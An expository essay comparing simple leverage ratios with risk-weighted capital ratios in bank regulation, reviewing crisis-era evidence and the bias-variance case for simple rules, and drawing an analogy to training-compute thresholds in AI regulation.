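# Simple regulatory rules and risk-sensitive models under deep uncertainty: leverage ratios in banking, compute thresholds in AI

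## Capital ratios, training compute and the difference between risk and uncertainty

Bank regulators use two main measures of whether a bank has enough capital to survive its losses. The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, with all assets counted equally regardless of risk. The risk-weighted capital ratio is the same capital divided by the bank's assets, each scaled by the regulator's or the bank's own estimate of its risk. Risk weighting uses far more information, but after the financial crisis of 2007–09, researchers at the Bank of England and elsewhere found that leverage ratios had been better predictors of which large banks would fail. They argued that simple rules can do better than elaborate ones where risks are hard to estimate.

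Lawmakers now face a similar choice in regulating artificial intelligence. Several AI laws place duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can measure computation fairly easily, and lawmakers use it as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. The question is whether the experience of banking supports such thresholds, or whether they discard information that regulators need.

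### What bank capital is

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with money it owes to others, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with its own funds, called capital, which come from shareholders and from past profits it has kept. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has already lent it out or invested it along with the money it owes. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against the common idea that capital is money a bank sets aside. In the accounts, capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes.

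That difference absorbs losses. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets fall in value but its debts to depositors stay the same, so its capital shrinks by the amount of the loss. The bank can carry on because it doesn't have to repay its shareholders while it stays in business, and it can stop paying them dividends. Once losses exceed capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. A bank with no capital would become insolvent in the first period it made a loss.

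Banks hold capital to absorb unexpected losses, because the interest on their loans can cover the expected ones. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. If it charges a little over 5% interest, the other 95 borrowers cover that loss. Unexpected losses can arise when a recession causes many borrowers to default together, or when the houses that secure a bank's mortgages fall in price. A bank can also fail in a run, when its depositors all want their money at once and it cannot sell its loans quickly enough to pay them. Neither capital ratio measures that danger directly, although doubts about a bank's capital can set off a run.

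### The two ratios and a worked example

Written out, the two measures differ only in the denominator:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposures

risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

Under the international standard now in force, *LEV20 Calculation*, exposures include derivatives and off-balance-sheet items as well as the assets on a bank's balance sheet. The standard comes from the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, and it sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. A low leverage ratio means high leverage, which is a lot of debt for each unit of capital.

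Two imaginary banks each have assets of 100 and no other exposures. Bank A's assets carry a risk weight of 20% and Bank B's carry 100%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 |
| Risk weight | 20% | 100% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 20 | 100 |
| Capital | 2 | 8 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 10% | 8% |
| Leverage ratio | 2% | 8% |

A is the safer bank by the risk-weighted ratio. If both banks lose 3% of their assets, A has assets of 97 against debts of 98 and is insolvent. B also has assets of 97, but it owes only 92 and still has capital of 5. The low risk weight on A's assets allowed it to operate with very little capital. Because those assets turned out to be no safer than B's, the leverage ratio was the better guide to which bank was safer.

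Suppose instead that the weights reflect a real difference, so that in a bad year A's assets lose 1% of their value while B's lose 10%. A ends the year with capital of 1. B is insolvent, with assets of 90 and debts of 92. A supervisor who looked only at leverage ratios would have worried about A, which falls below the 3% minimum, and left B alone.

Which ranking is right depends on how much riskier B's assets are than A's. A fails when it loses more than 2, and B fails when it loses more than 8. If B's assets lose more than four times as much as A's in a crisis, B fails first and the risk-weighted ranking is right. Below that multiple, A fails first and the leverage ranking is right. The weights of 20% and 100% amount to an estimate that the multiple is five. If it is actually three and a half, the risk-weighted ranking is wrong, so the case for risk weighting depends on someone being able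 to estimate the multiple fairly well.

### From fixed weights to banks' own models

Regulators made the risk estimates for the first international capital standard themselves and kept them rough. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt and other disturbances. In the early 1980s, the Latin American debt crisis added to the committee members' fears that the big international banks were running down their capital. They responded with the 1988 accord, later known as Basel I, which required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

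The Basel Committee's 1988 accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, contains just five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. An ordinary corporate loan carried a weight of 100%, so a bank needed £8 of capital for every £100 it lent to a company. A residential mortgage carried 50% and needed £4. The Committee had considered the plain leverage ratio, which it called the gearing ratio, but preferred weights for three reasons. They allowed fairer comparisons between countries with different banking systems, took in off-balance-sheet commitments more easily, and did not discourage banks from holding liquid, low-risk assets. The third reason points to a real weakness of an unweighted rule, which requires as much capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan. The Committee conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and said that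 capital ratios taken in isolation could be a misleading guide to a bank's strength.

These broad risk categories soon drew criticism. Because all corporate loans carried the same weight, a bank could replace sound borrowers with shaky ones at higher interest rates without having to hold more capital. The San Francisco Fed's *The Basel Proposal for a New Capital Adequacy Framework* (1999) described this shift and concluded that such crude requirements did not necessarily reflect a bank's true risks. In October 1999 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a bankers' conference that a one-size-fits-all approach was "inefficient and, frankly, untenable", according to American Banker's *Let Banks' Size, Risk Dictate Capital Rules, Greenspan Proposes*. The reasoning was sound but incomplete. If capital requirements followed risk closely, a bank would gain nothing by exchanging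 safe loans for dangerous ones within the same category.

The Committee had already amended the accord in January 1996 to cover the assets that banks trade, and for the first time let banks use their own statistical models ("internal models") to set the capital requirement. These were value-at-risk models, which estimate a loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small probability over a given period.

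Lending followed in June 2004 with Basel II. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) set out to make requirements "significantly more risk-sensitive" while keeping the total amount of capital in the system broadly the same. Banks without their supervisor's approval for internal ratings used fixed weights, many of them tied to the grades of credit rating agencies. Banks with approval could use the internal ratings-based approach, and Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, break its simpler version into three steps:

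1. The bank ranks its borrowers and sorts them into grades.
2. It estimates, for each grade, the average probability that a borrower will default within the next year.
3. A formula written by the Committee turns that probability into a capital requirement, set so that the bank's losses should exceed its capital in only one year in a thousand.

Basel II therefore left only part of the calculation to the banks, which supplied estimates for a formula set by the Committee. Even this reliance on banks' own figures was new, and the Committee encouraged it by giving banks an incentive to move to the more advanced methods.

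The rulebook grew accordingly, from 30 pages for Basel I to 347 for Basel II. Haldane and Madouros (2012), who give these figures in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, estimate that the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital ratio rose from fewer than ten to several million. The Committee's 2004 text still allowed national authorities to add a leverage ratio, the older kind of measure, partly to deal with "potential uncertainties" in the measurement of risk. The new framework became available only at the end of 2006, and its most advanced methods a year later. The ratios that banks reported just before the crisis were therefore still based largely on the 1988 weights, which affects what we can learn from the crisis about internal models.

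### Risk and uncertainty

Whether anyone can estimate such weights depends partly on the kind of ignorance involved. The standard distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where it is not. Throwing dice involves risk in this sense, and so does storing champagne in bottles that sometimes burst. The cellar's owner can't predict which bottles will burst, but can count last year's breakages and treat the loss as a regular cost. This doesn't work under uncertainty, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with similar cases. Later writers often use "deep uncertainty" for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities or even list the possible outcomes.

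Bank lending involves both risk and uncertainty. Defaults on a large number of mortgages in ordinary years are much like Knight's bottles, but the chance that those mortgages will default together in a financial crisis is not. Aikman and colleagues give several reasons. Crises are rare, so there are few precedents. Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can be harmless or ruinous depending on its place in the network. The system's behaviour also depends on people's changing beliefs about its future. Yet capital exists to cover these rare events. The Basel II formula is calibrated to a loss that should occur once in a thousand years, while a typical credit-risk model, according to Haldane and Madouros, uses 20 to 30 years of data.

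Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was perfectly sharp. He allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped, and that a person facing a single decision may act the same way in either case. The distinction also does not by itself establish that simple rules are better. When the probabilities are known, a rule that ignores relevant information cannot predict more accurately than one that uses all of it properly. That guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities have to be estimated from thin data, because the estimates may do more harm than good, so which rule predicts better has to be tested.

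### Three ways to judge a rule

One test of the rule is how well it predicts which banks will fail. Suppose a supervisor flags every bank whose leverage ratio is below some threshold and then waits to see which banks fail. The miss rate is the share of failed banks that the supervisor did not flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of surviving banks that the supervisor flagged.

Imagine 100 banks, of which 20 later fail. With a threshold of 3% the supervisor flags 20 banks, and 12 of them fail. That leaves 8 misses, a rate of 40%, and 8 false alarms among the 80 survivors, a rate of 10%. With the threshold at 4% the supervisor flags 40 banks, of which 16 fail. The miss rate drops to 20% and the false alarm rate rises to 30%. Someone who minds both errors equally has no reason to prefer either threshold, because the two rates add up to 50% each time. Someone who thinks a bank collapse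 far worse than an unnecessary inspection should choose 4%. Aikman and colleagues express this choice as a weight, *w*, and look for the rule that minimises

*w* × false alarm rate − (1 − *w*) × hit rate,

where the hit rate is one minus the miss rate. A low *w* suits a regulator who fears misses most. No statistical method can supply *w*, since it depends on what each kind of error costs.

A rule should also be tested out of sample, on cases that played no part in its design. A model with enough adjustable parts can match past failures almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns in the data, and then do badly on new cases. When Aikman and colleagues compared ways of combining several warning signs, they set up each method on a random 70% of their banks, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 1,000 times. This test is limited because all the banks had gone through the same crisis,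 so a rule that passes it can still fail in a different kind of crisis.

Predictive accuracy is only one test of a rule, because a rule also changes the behaviour of the people it applies to. A leverage requirement gives a bank a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones that earn more, a stronger form of the incentive that Basel I was criticised for creating in corporate lending. Banks that use internal models are tempted to choose the estimates that produce the lowest capital requirement. An indicator that works well in historical data may therefore work less well once it has legal force.

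A supervisor must also be able to enforce the rule. Anyone could work out a capital ratio under Basel I with pen and paper. Haldane and Madouros argue that the risk weights became so detailed under Basel II that outsiders found it nearly impossible to explain why they differed between banks. Simple measures have similar but smaller problems. American accounting rules let banks offset some derivatives against each other, so a bank can report lower total assets, and therefore a higher leverage ratio, in the United States than it would for the same business elsewhere.

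### Training compute and capability evaluations

The same three tests apply to AI rules. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. Like the leverage ratio, it counts every unit equally, whatever the model's data, training method or purpose.

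A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as cyberattack or biology. A rule that based duties on the results would be risk-sensitive, meaning that its requirements would vary with the estimated risk of each model. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run, whereas an evaluation requires a working model and testers skilled enough to find out what it can do. Under a compute threshold, a miss is a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless model that crosses it.

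## 2000 to 2012: Which capital ratio foresaw bank failures

American bank supervisors have compared banks' capital with their assets or deposits since the nineteenth century, at first only as a rule of thumb. The United States made minimum capital ratios compulsory in 1981 and added the Basel risk weights around 1990. Hundreds of American banks failed between 1989 and 1993, which gave researchers a chance to compare the simple ratios with the risk-weighted ones. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did so while the Basel Committee was working on Basel II.

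### American bank failures of 1989 to 1993

Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000), in *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, studied all US commercial banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They left out acquired banks, because many of those had been in trouble. They counted each bank once a year until it failed, which gave 628 failures and 43,643 cases of survival.

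They compared three ratios with the same numerator, Tier 1 capital, which consists mostly of common shares and retained profits. The denominators were total assets (the leverage ratio), risk-weighted assets, and gross revenue, meaning all the bank's income before expenses. Revenue is as easy to look up as total assets, and it adjusts crudely for risk, since banks usually take on riskier business only if it pays more.

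One way to compare the ratios is to rank the banks by each of them, flag the weakest 5% or 10%, and count the failed banks that escape the flag. The figures of Estrella and colleagues give these miss rates:

| Failures missed | Leverage ratio | Capital to gross revenue | Risk-weighted capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year, weakest 5% flagged | 8.1% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Within one year, weakest 10% flagged | 4.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
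| In the second year, weakest 5% flagged | 33.5% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| In the second year, weakest 10% flagged | 21.7% | 19.8% | 17.2% |

The three capital ratios predicted failures within one year about equally well, partly because 231 of the 628 banks that failed in that time had already run out of capital when the year began. A bank with negative capital has a negative ratio whatever the denominator, so these failures don't help distinguish the ratios. The risk-weighted ratio did better on second-year failures, where only 24 of the 465 banks had already run out of capital. Flagging the weakest 5% of banks by the risk-weighted ratio caught 21 more of these failures than flagging them by the leverage ratio.

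The study also used logit regressions, which estimate how the probability of an event changes with one or more measurements. Each ratio on its own predicted failure within a year, in every year of the sample, at the 1% significance level. (If a ratio had no connection with failure, a result that strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.) To test how well each ratio ranked the banks, the study paired every failed bank with every survivor and counted how often the model gave the failed bank the higher probability of failing. For failures in 1989, the leverage ratio ranked 98.0% of these pairs correctly and the risk-weighted ratio 97.0%. For failures one to two years ahead, the risk-weighted ratio scored higher in all four years that could be tested, by between one and four percentage points.

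The risk-weighted ratio's lead was clearest in the longest test, which measured the capital of 8,664 banks in early 1988 and followed them to the end of 1993. On a measure of fit where zero means no explanatory power, the risk-weighted ratio scored 0.047, the leverage ratio 0.032 and the revenue ratio 0.024. All three scores are low because the regressions forecast up to six years ahead. Estrella and colleagues suggest that differences in risk take time to show. A loan that will probably default within three years is still unlikely to default next month, so over a short period the risk weights can exaggerate the difference between a risky bank and a safe one.

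They thought simple ratios were useful as a cheap backstop that would prompt supervisors to act, but poorly suited to setting a bank's best level of capital, and they did not recommend replacing the risk weights. American law already worked partly this way. A 1991 act required supervisors to close a bank whose capital fell below a critical level, roughly a leverage ratio of 2%. In the 1989–93 data, a 2% threshold gives false alarms for only 0.5% of the survivors but misses 33% of the banks that failed within a year. At a threshold of 5.75%, both error rates are 5.7%.

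### Large banks in the crisis of 2007–09

At the end of June 2007 the savings bank Washington Mutual had assets of $312 billion and Tier 1 capital equal to 7% of its risk-weighted assets, according to a written statement to Congress by Jarsulic (2012). Under American rules, a bank needed at least 6% on this measure to count as well capitalised. Washington Mutual failed in the third quarter of 2008, and JPMorgan Chase acquired it.

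One case is weak evidence, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) soon found a similar pattern among global financial institutions. The IMF's *Press Points for Chapter 3* (2009), a summary of part of its April 2009 stability report, says that leverage ratios and return on assets were the most reliable signs of which institutions would be vulnerable. Capital asset ratios and data on bad loans had no predictive power. An article on the economics site VoxEU about the chapter makes clear that these capital ratios were risk-weighted.

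Haldane and Madouros extended the comparison in their speech at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They used preliminary research by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the Bank of England economist Sujit Kapadia on about 100 banks, each with assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006. Following a classification by the economists Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia, they counted as failures both banks that went into resolution (an official winding-up or restructuring) and banks that needed government intervention. By that definition, 37 of the banks failed.

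The failed banks had entered the crisis with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, a difference significant at the 1% level. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. The logit regressions gave these coefficients, with standard errors in brackets and an asterisk for significance at the 1% level:

| Large global banks | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted capital ratio |
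|---|---|---|
| Each ratio alone | −0.37 (0.13)* | −0.16 (0.11) |
| Both ratios together | −0.35 (0.13)* | −0.07 (0.11) |
| Each ratio with national economic data | −0.53 (0.19)* | −0.09 (0.12) |

A coefficient of −0.37 means each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure. Adding the risk-weighted ratio barely changed that estimate. The national data in the last row are the current account balance and bank lending in 2007, both relative to the size of the economy, and average economic growth from 2007 to 2011. The result with these data included makes it less likely that the leverage ratio only picked out banks in the countries with the worst recessions. A supervisor couldn't have made this forecast in 2006, though, because the growth figure wasn't yet known, and bank failures themselves reduce growth.

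Haldane and Madouros also tried different definitions of capital on 45 of the banks for which they had full data. They measured fit with McFadden's R², which is zero for a model that explains nothing. Tier 1 capital scored 0.023 when divided by risk-weighted assets and 0.177 when divided by unweighted assets. Replacing Tier 1 capital with the stock market value of the bank's shares raised the score only a little further, to 0.216. They emphasise that this final measure has roughly ten times the explanatory power of the official one, but most of the gain came from dropping the risk weights. The market-value ratio is simple only to calculate, because a share price already reflects investors' opinions about how risky the bank's assets are.

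### Thousands of smaller American banks

The result reversed when Haldane and Madouros turned to about 8,500 FDIC-insured banks, most of them small and regional. They counted a bank as failed if it had entered receivership, in which the authorities take over a bank to wind it up. From 2007 onwards, 442 banks failed. The leverage ratio alone had a coefficient of −0.01, which was not significant even at the 10% level, while the risk-weighted ratio's was −0.06 and significant at the 1% level.

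With both ratios in the regression, the risk-weighted ratio's coefficient was −0.22 and the leverage ratio's was +0.27, both highly significant. The positive sign, which seems to link more capital with more failures, follows from how the two ratios are related. Off-balance-sheet items aside, the leverage ratio equals the risk-weighted ratio multiplied by the bank's average risk weight, so if two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with a higher average weight. The regression suggests that banks with riskier assets failed more often even after the Basel weights had partly adjusted for the risk. For these banks the weights apparently did not rise enough with risk, and a regulator who ignored them would have lost useful information. Estrella and colleagues found the same change of sign in their long-run data, although they warn that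 joint coefficients are hard to interpret when the ratios are closely correlated.

Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio could reflect. Or the risks of small banks' business may be easier to estimate, so that risk weights work better for them.

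To decide between the two, they tested how well models of varying complexity predicted failure among the small banks. The complicated model used the five CAMEL indicators, which are common in bank supervision: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to the whole sample, three indicators were significant: the capital ratio, the return on assets, and the share of assets held in cash, bank deposits and government bonds.

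They then estimated the model on a random sample of banks and used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, repeating this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model made larger errors than any single indicator, and larger errors than a model that gave every bank the same probability of failure. With 1,000 banks, it was more accurate than that constant prediction but still less accurate than the liquidity indicator alone.

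This does show that a model with several coefficients can do badly when it has few cases to learn from, for reasons that statistical theory explains. About 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 had only around five failures for estimating five coefficients and an intercept. But the constant prediction ranks all banks equally, so it is no use to a supervisor deciding which to inspect. Its average error is low mainly because failures are rare.

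The test also cannot show whether the leverage ratio predicts bank failure better than the risk-weighted ratio, because it did not include the leverage ratio. It found that one liquidity measure beat the five indicators of the CAMEL model, whose capital indicator was the risk-weighted ratio. In a September 2012 blog post, the legal scholar James Kwak overlooked the leverage ratio's absence. He attributed the better performance of risk weights among small banks to the large sample, and took the random-sample test as proof that simple measures win among small banks too. The test cannot settle which of the two explanations for the reversal is right.

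### Millions of parameters and a few decades of data

The speech also argued against internal models on grounds that did not depend on the failure data. Basel III, agreed in 2010, ran to 616 pages, almost double the length of Basel II. National rules grew faster, from 18 pages in the United States and 13 in Britain under Basel I to more than 1,000 in each country under Basel III.

Haldane and Madouros thought the number of estimates behind a capital ratio mattered more than the page count. Based largely on one British bank, they put the number of parameters needed to estimate defaults and losses at 400 to 600 for mortgages, 100 to 140 for credit cards and 500 to 1,500 for wholesale lending, plus a few dozen for small businesses. Turning these estimates into capital requirements multiplies the count by about ten. A bank's traded assets require far more parameters, because a value-at-risk model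 has to estimate how each source of risk moves with every other. A model with 3,000 sources of risk, typical for a large bank, requires about 4.5 million of these estimates, which banks might make from less than five years of data.

The two authors tested how much data a model needs to forecast well. They simulated the daily returns of an imaginary asset from a formula they had chosen, so they knew the true model. They then compared forecasts of the asset's volatility from simpler and more complicated versions of the formula, each estimated from limited past data. With less than about two years of data, a simpler version made better forecasts than the true model. The true model made better forecasts only with more than 400 years of data, and its advantage became material only at around 1,000 years.

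Two tests on real prices gave similar but less dramatic results. For a portfolio of silver, wheat and hogs, with prices going back to 1890, simple averages of past movements gave better value-at-risk forecasts than a complicated model when both had 20 to 30 years of data, and did at least as well with 75 years. For portfolios of American shares between 2005 and 2012, the two kinds of model did about equally well with two or three shares, and the simple one did progressively better as the number of shares increased.

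These experiments are good evidence that large risk models can be unreliable, but they do not explain the result for the large banks. The risk-weighted ratios of 2006 still came mostly from the fixed weights of 1988, so the comparison was largely between crude weights and no weights. The crude weights may have misjudged which assets would lose money, but we cannot tell from the 2006 data whether finer weights would have done better or worse.

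### What Haldane and Madouros proposed

Haldane and Madouros made five policy proposals:

1. Remove internal models from the Basel rules and use standard weights for broad classes of assets. They regarded minimum levels for the models' results as a weaker remedy, since these would leave all the complexity in place.
2. Give the leverage ratio a larger role, and consider measuring capital by market value.
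3. Rely more on the judgement of supervisors, who should be fewer and more experienced and work from a shorter rulebook, and on investors, who need clearer and more consistent information about risk weights.
4. Charge banks for complexity, which the rules had in effect subsidised by allowing lower capital to those that used internal models.
5. Change the structure of the industry, for example by limiting the size of banks or separating commercial from investment banking.

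Basel III was introducing an international leverage requirement for the first time, but only as a backstop to the risk-weighted one. The researchers argued that for the largest banks the evidence, if anything, supported making the risk-weighted requirement the backstop instead. But they accepted that a binding leverage requirement may push banks into riskier assets, so they suggested putting the two ratios on a more equal footing.

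They also thought the Basel minimum of 3% was too low. The largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in this crisis, while a threshold of about 4% would have minimised misses and false alarms. The two figures differ because they reflect different choices about how many safe banks to burden in order to catch the dangerous ones. Both were calculated in hindsight from the same banks, so they describe the best thresholds for a past crisis. For the small American banks of 1989–93, the threshold that balanced misses against false alarms was nearer 6%.

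### Evidence from share prices

In *Bank Capital*, Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013) avoided having to define failure by testing whether better-capitalised banks had higher share returns during the crisis. According to their slides from a November 2011 presentation in Chicago, the sample covered 381 banks in 12 countries, including 91 with assets above $50 billion. They related each bank's quarterly returns from 2006 to early 2009 to its capital at different stages of the crisis, controlling for differences between countries, the date, and other characteristics of the banks.

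Before the crisis, neither ratio was significantly related to stock returns. From the third quarter of 2007, each extra percentage point of Tier 1 leverage ratio at a large bank was associated with a quarterly return about 0.54 percentage points higher (significant at the 1% level). Large banks' shares were then losing 4.7% a quarter on average. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the estimate rose to 0.72. The corresponding estimates for the risk-weighted Tier 1 ratio were 0.17 and 0.12, neither significant. Among the smaller banks in the sample, neither ratio was significantly related to returns in any period, so here too the leverage ratio's advantage was confined to large banks.

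Some connection between leverage and share returns is inevitable. If the assets of two banks fall by 1%, a bank with capital equal to 4% of its assets loses a quarter of its capital, and one with 8% loses an eighth. Accurate risk weights should have improved on this by showing whose assets would fall furthest, but the results suggest that for large banks they did not. The leverage ratio's statistical advantage is smaller than the difference in significance makes it look, because the regressions explained almost the same share of the variation in returns during the crisis, 15% with the risk-weighted ratio and 16% with the leverage ratio. Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues concluded that regulators should put more emphasis on the leverage ratio, especially for large banks, and saw the plan to add a minimum leverage ratio to the risk-weighted requirement as a step in that direction.

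### How much the large-bank result can bear

With only 37 failures, the standard error on the risk-weighted ratio's coefficient is large, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.38 to slightly above zero. The evidence that the leverage ratio predicted failure is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the risk-weighted ratio was useless. The 37 failures also provide less evidence than 37 independent events would, because banks in the same country faced the same housing market and the same government, which might rescue several at once.

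Counting rescues as failures was hard to avoid, since governments let few very large banks collapse. But it made whether a bank counted as a failure depend partly on political decisions. A bank that took capital from its government counts as a failure, but would have counted as a survivor if it had raised the same amount from private investors. Some survivors may have stayed in business only because governments rescued banks that owed them money. It is hard to say which way these errors bias the result. The share-price evidence does not depend on the classification, and it still favours the leverage ratio for large banks.

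The IMF, Haldane and Madouros, and Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues all studied large banks in the same few years of a single crisis. Their agreement shows that the finding does not depend on one method, but they do not test it on new events. Haldane and Madouros cite the earlier study by Estrella and colleagues as further support for the view that leverage ratios predict failure at least as well as risk-weighted ones. That fits the study's results over one year, but the risk-weighted ratio predicted better over longer periods. The longer periods matter here because Haldane and Madouros used figures from the end of 2006, well over a year before many of the failures.

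The most serious difficulty is that banks had spent years managing their risk-weighted ratios. A bank short of capital could meet the Basel requirement by moving into assets with low risk weights. As banks adjusted, the ratio would have become less useful for telling them apart. The slides by Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues show a sign of this among large banks, whose risk-weighted Tier 1 ratios had a standard deviation of about 23% of the median, against 37% for their leverage ratios. No international rule had yet given banks a reason to manage their leverage ratios, so differences in those ratios could still reflect how much risk each bank had taken.

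If that explains the result, the leverage ratio predicted failures well partly because most regulators had not set a minimum for it. The American evidence fits this explanation. American banks had faced minimum ratios of capital to unweighted assets since the 1980s, and by 2006 the leverage ratio had almost no predictive value among the thousands of smaller ones. But the evidence also fits the other explanation, that small banks' risks are easier to measure.

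The 2012 evidence shows that, among about 100 of the world's largest banks, a low leverage ratio at the end of 2006 predicted failure or rescue in the following crisis better than a low risk-weighted ratio did. But these banks had chosen their assets mainly under risk-weighted rules. If regulators had required a leverage ratio of 4% or 7% in those years, some banks would have raised capital and others would have exchanged safe assets for riskier ones. A regression on the banks as they were cannot be used to estimate how many would have done each.

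## 2014: Why a rule with fewer parameters can predict better

In the crisis data, a crude ratio identified failing large banks better than a finer one, but that result does not explain how ignoring information could improve a prediction. Statisticians have a standard explanation. In 2014 Aikman and colleagues, economists at the Bank of England and psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, applied it to bank regulation. They published a revised version of their paper in an academic journal in 2021.

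### Bias, variance and noise

Anyone who estimates a model from past data would have got slightly different estimates from a different sample. If we imagine repeating the exercise with many samples, the average squared error of the predictions splits into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the model's average prediction, across all those samples, and the true value. Variance measures how far the predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A rule with no estimated parameters has no variance, because it gives the same answer whatever the data, but it usually has some bias. A flexible model has less bias but more variance, because it estimates more parameters from the same observations.

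Suppose a regulator wants to predict the yearly losses on two classes of loan. Class A loses 4% a year on average and class B loses 6%, though the regulator doesn't know this. Yearly losses vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, independently from year to year. A simple rule predicts 5% for both classes. It is one point away from each true average, so its squared bias is 1, and its variance is 0 because the prediction never changes. A model uses each class's average loss over the past *n* years as its prediction. It has no bias, and its variance is 3² ÷ *n*. The variation in the predicted year's losses adds 9 to the expected squared error of both.

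| Years of data | Simple rule: bias² + variance | Model: bias² + variance | Simple rule: total error | Model: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 10.00 | 10.80 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 9.45 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 9.09 |

With five years of data, the simple rule predicts better than the model, even though it is wrong about both classes, but the model predicts better with more than nine years. Their total errors are close because most of the error is noise, so a regulator would need many years of forecasts to find out which method was better.

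The simple rule also depends on 5% being a good number. If the regulator had chosen 7%, the rule would be wrong by three percentage points for class A and one for class B. Its average squared bias would be 5, and the model would do better than the rule with only two years of data. Estimating fewer parameters helps only if someone has fixed the others at roughly the right values.

The simplest model is not always the best, either. Aikman and colleagues reproduce an example based on daily temperatures in London in 2000, in which the true curve is a polynomial of degree 3 (an equation with terms up to the cube of the date). The researchers fitted polynomials of different degrees to samples of 30 noisy readings. High-degree curves fitted the readings most closely, but degree 3 predicted the whole year best. Degree 2, which cannot have the right shape, still predicted better than degree 10, but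 predictions got worse as the degree fell below 3. The volatility experiment by Haldane and Madouros, in which simplified formulas beat the true one on short samples of data, shows the same effect.

### Equal weights against optimised portfolios

Investment research provides a well-known test on real data. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best combination of expected return and risk. His method needs the average return and variance of every asset and the covariance of every pair, which makes (*N*² + 3*N*) ÷ 2 estimates for *N* assets. Neth, Meder and colleagues, in *Homo heuristicus in the financial world* (2014), give the totals as 65 for 10 assets and 5,150 for 100. An investor who puts an equal share, 1/*N*, into each asset needs no estimates.

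*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal weighting with 14 models, including Markowitz's and many later attempts to make it less sensitive to estimation error. None of the models was consistently better than equal weighting across seven sets of return data. One of the measures used was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

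Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how much estimation reduced the performance of optimised portfolios. For a set of American sector portfolios, Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when it used the whole history, including the test months. When it used only the previous 120 months to choose each month's portfolio, the ratio fell to 0.08, below the 0.19 for equal weights.

The draft explains the drop with two imaginary assets. Both have an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99, so they rise and fall almost together. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula recommends putting 635% of the money into it and borrowing and selling 535% worth of the second. The weights shift this far because the high correlation makes the formula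 treat the second asset as an almost perfect hedge for the first. With a correlation of 0.5, the same error would change the weights only to 59% and 41%.

DeMiguel and colleagues then calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need to beat equal weighting. With figures typical of the American stock market, the method would need more than 3,000 months of data (about 250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (about 500 years) for 50. Investors usually estimate these models from five or ten years of data.

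*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2023) derives nearly the same figures from theory, 3,205 and 6,410 months. These figures assume that equal weights achieve 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. If equal weights achieved only half of it, the same formula would give about 430 months for 25 assets. The 250-year figure therefore reflects both how well equal weighting works for American shares and how hard returns are to estimate. Yuan and Zhou prove that equal weighting approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if one common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. Under those conditions, the simple rule has hardly any bias.

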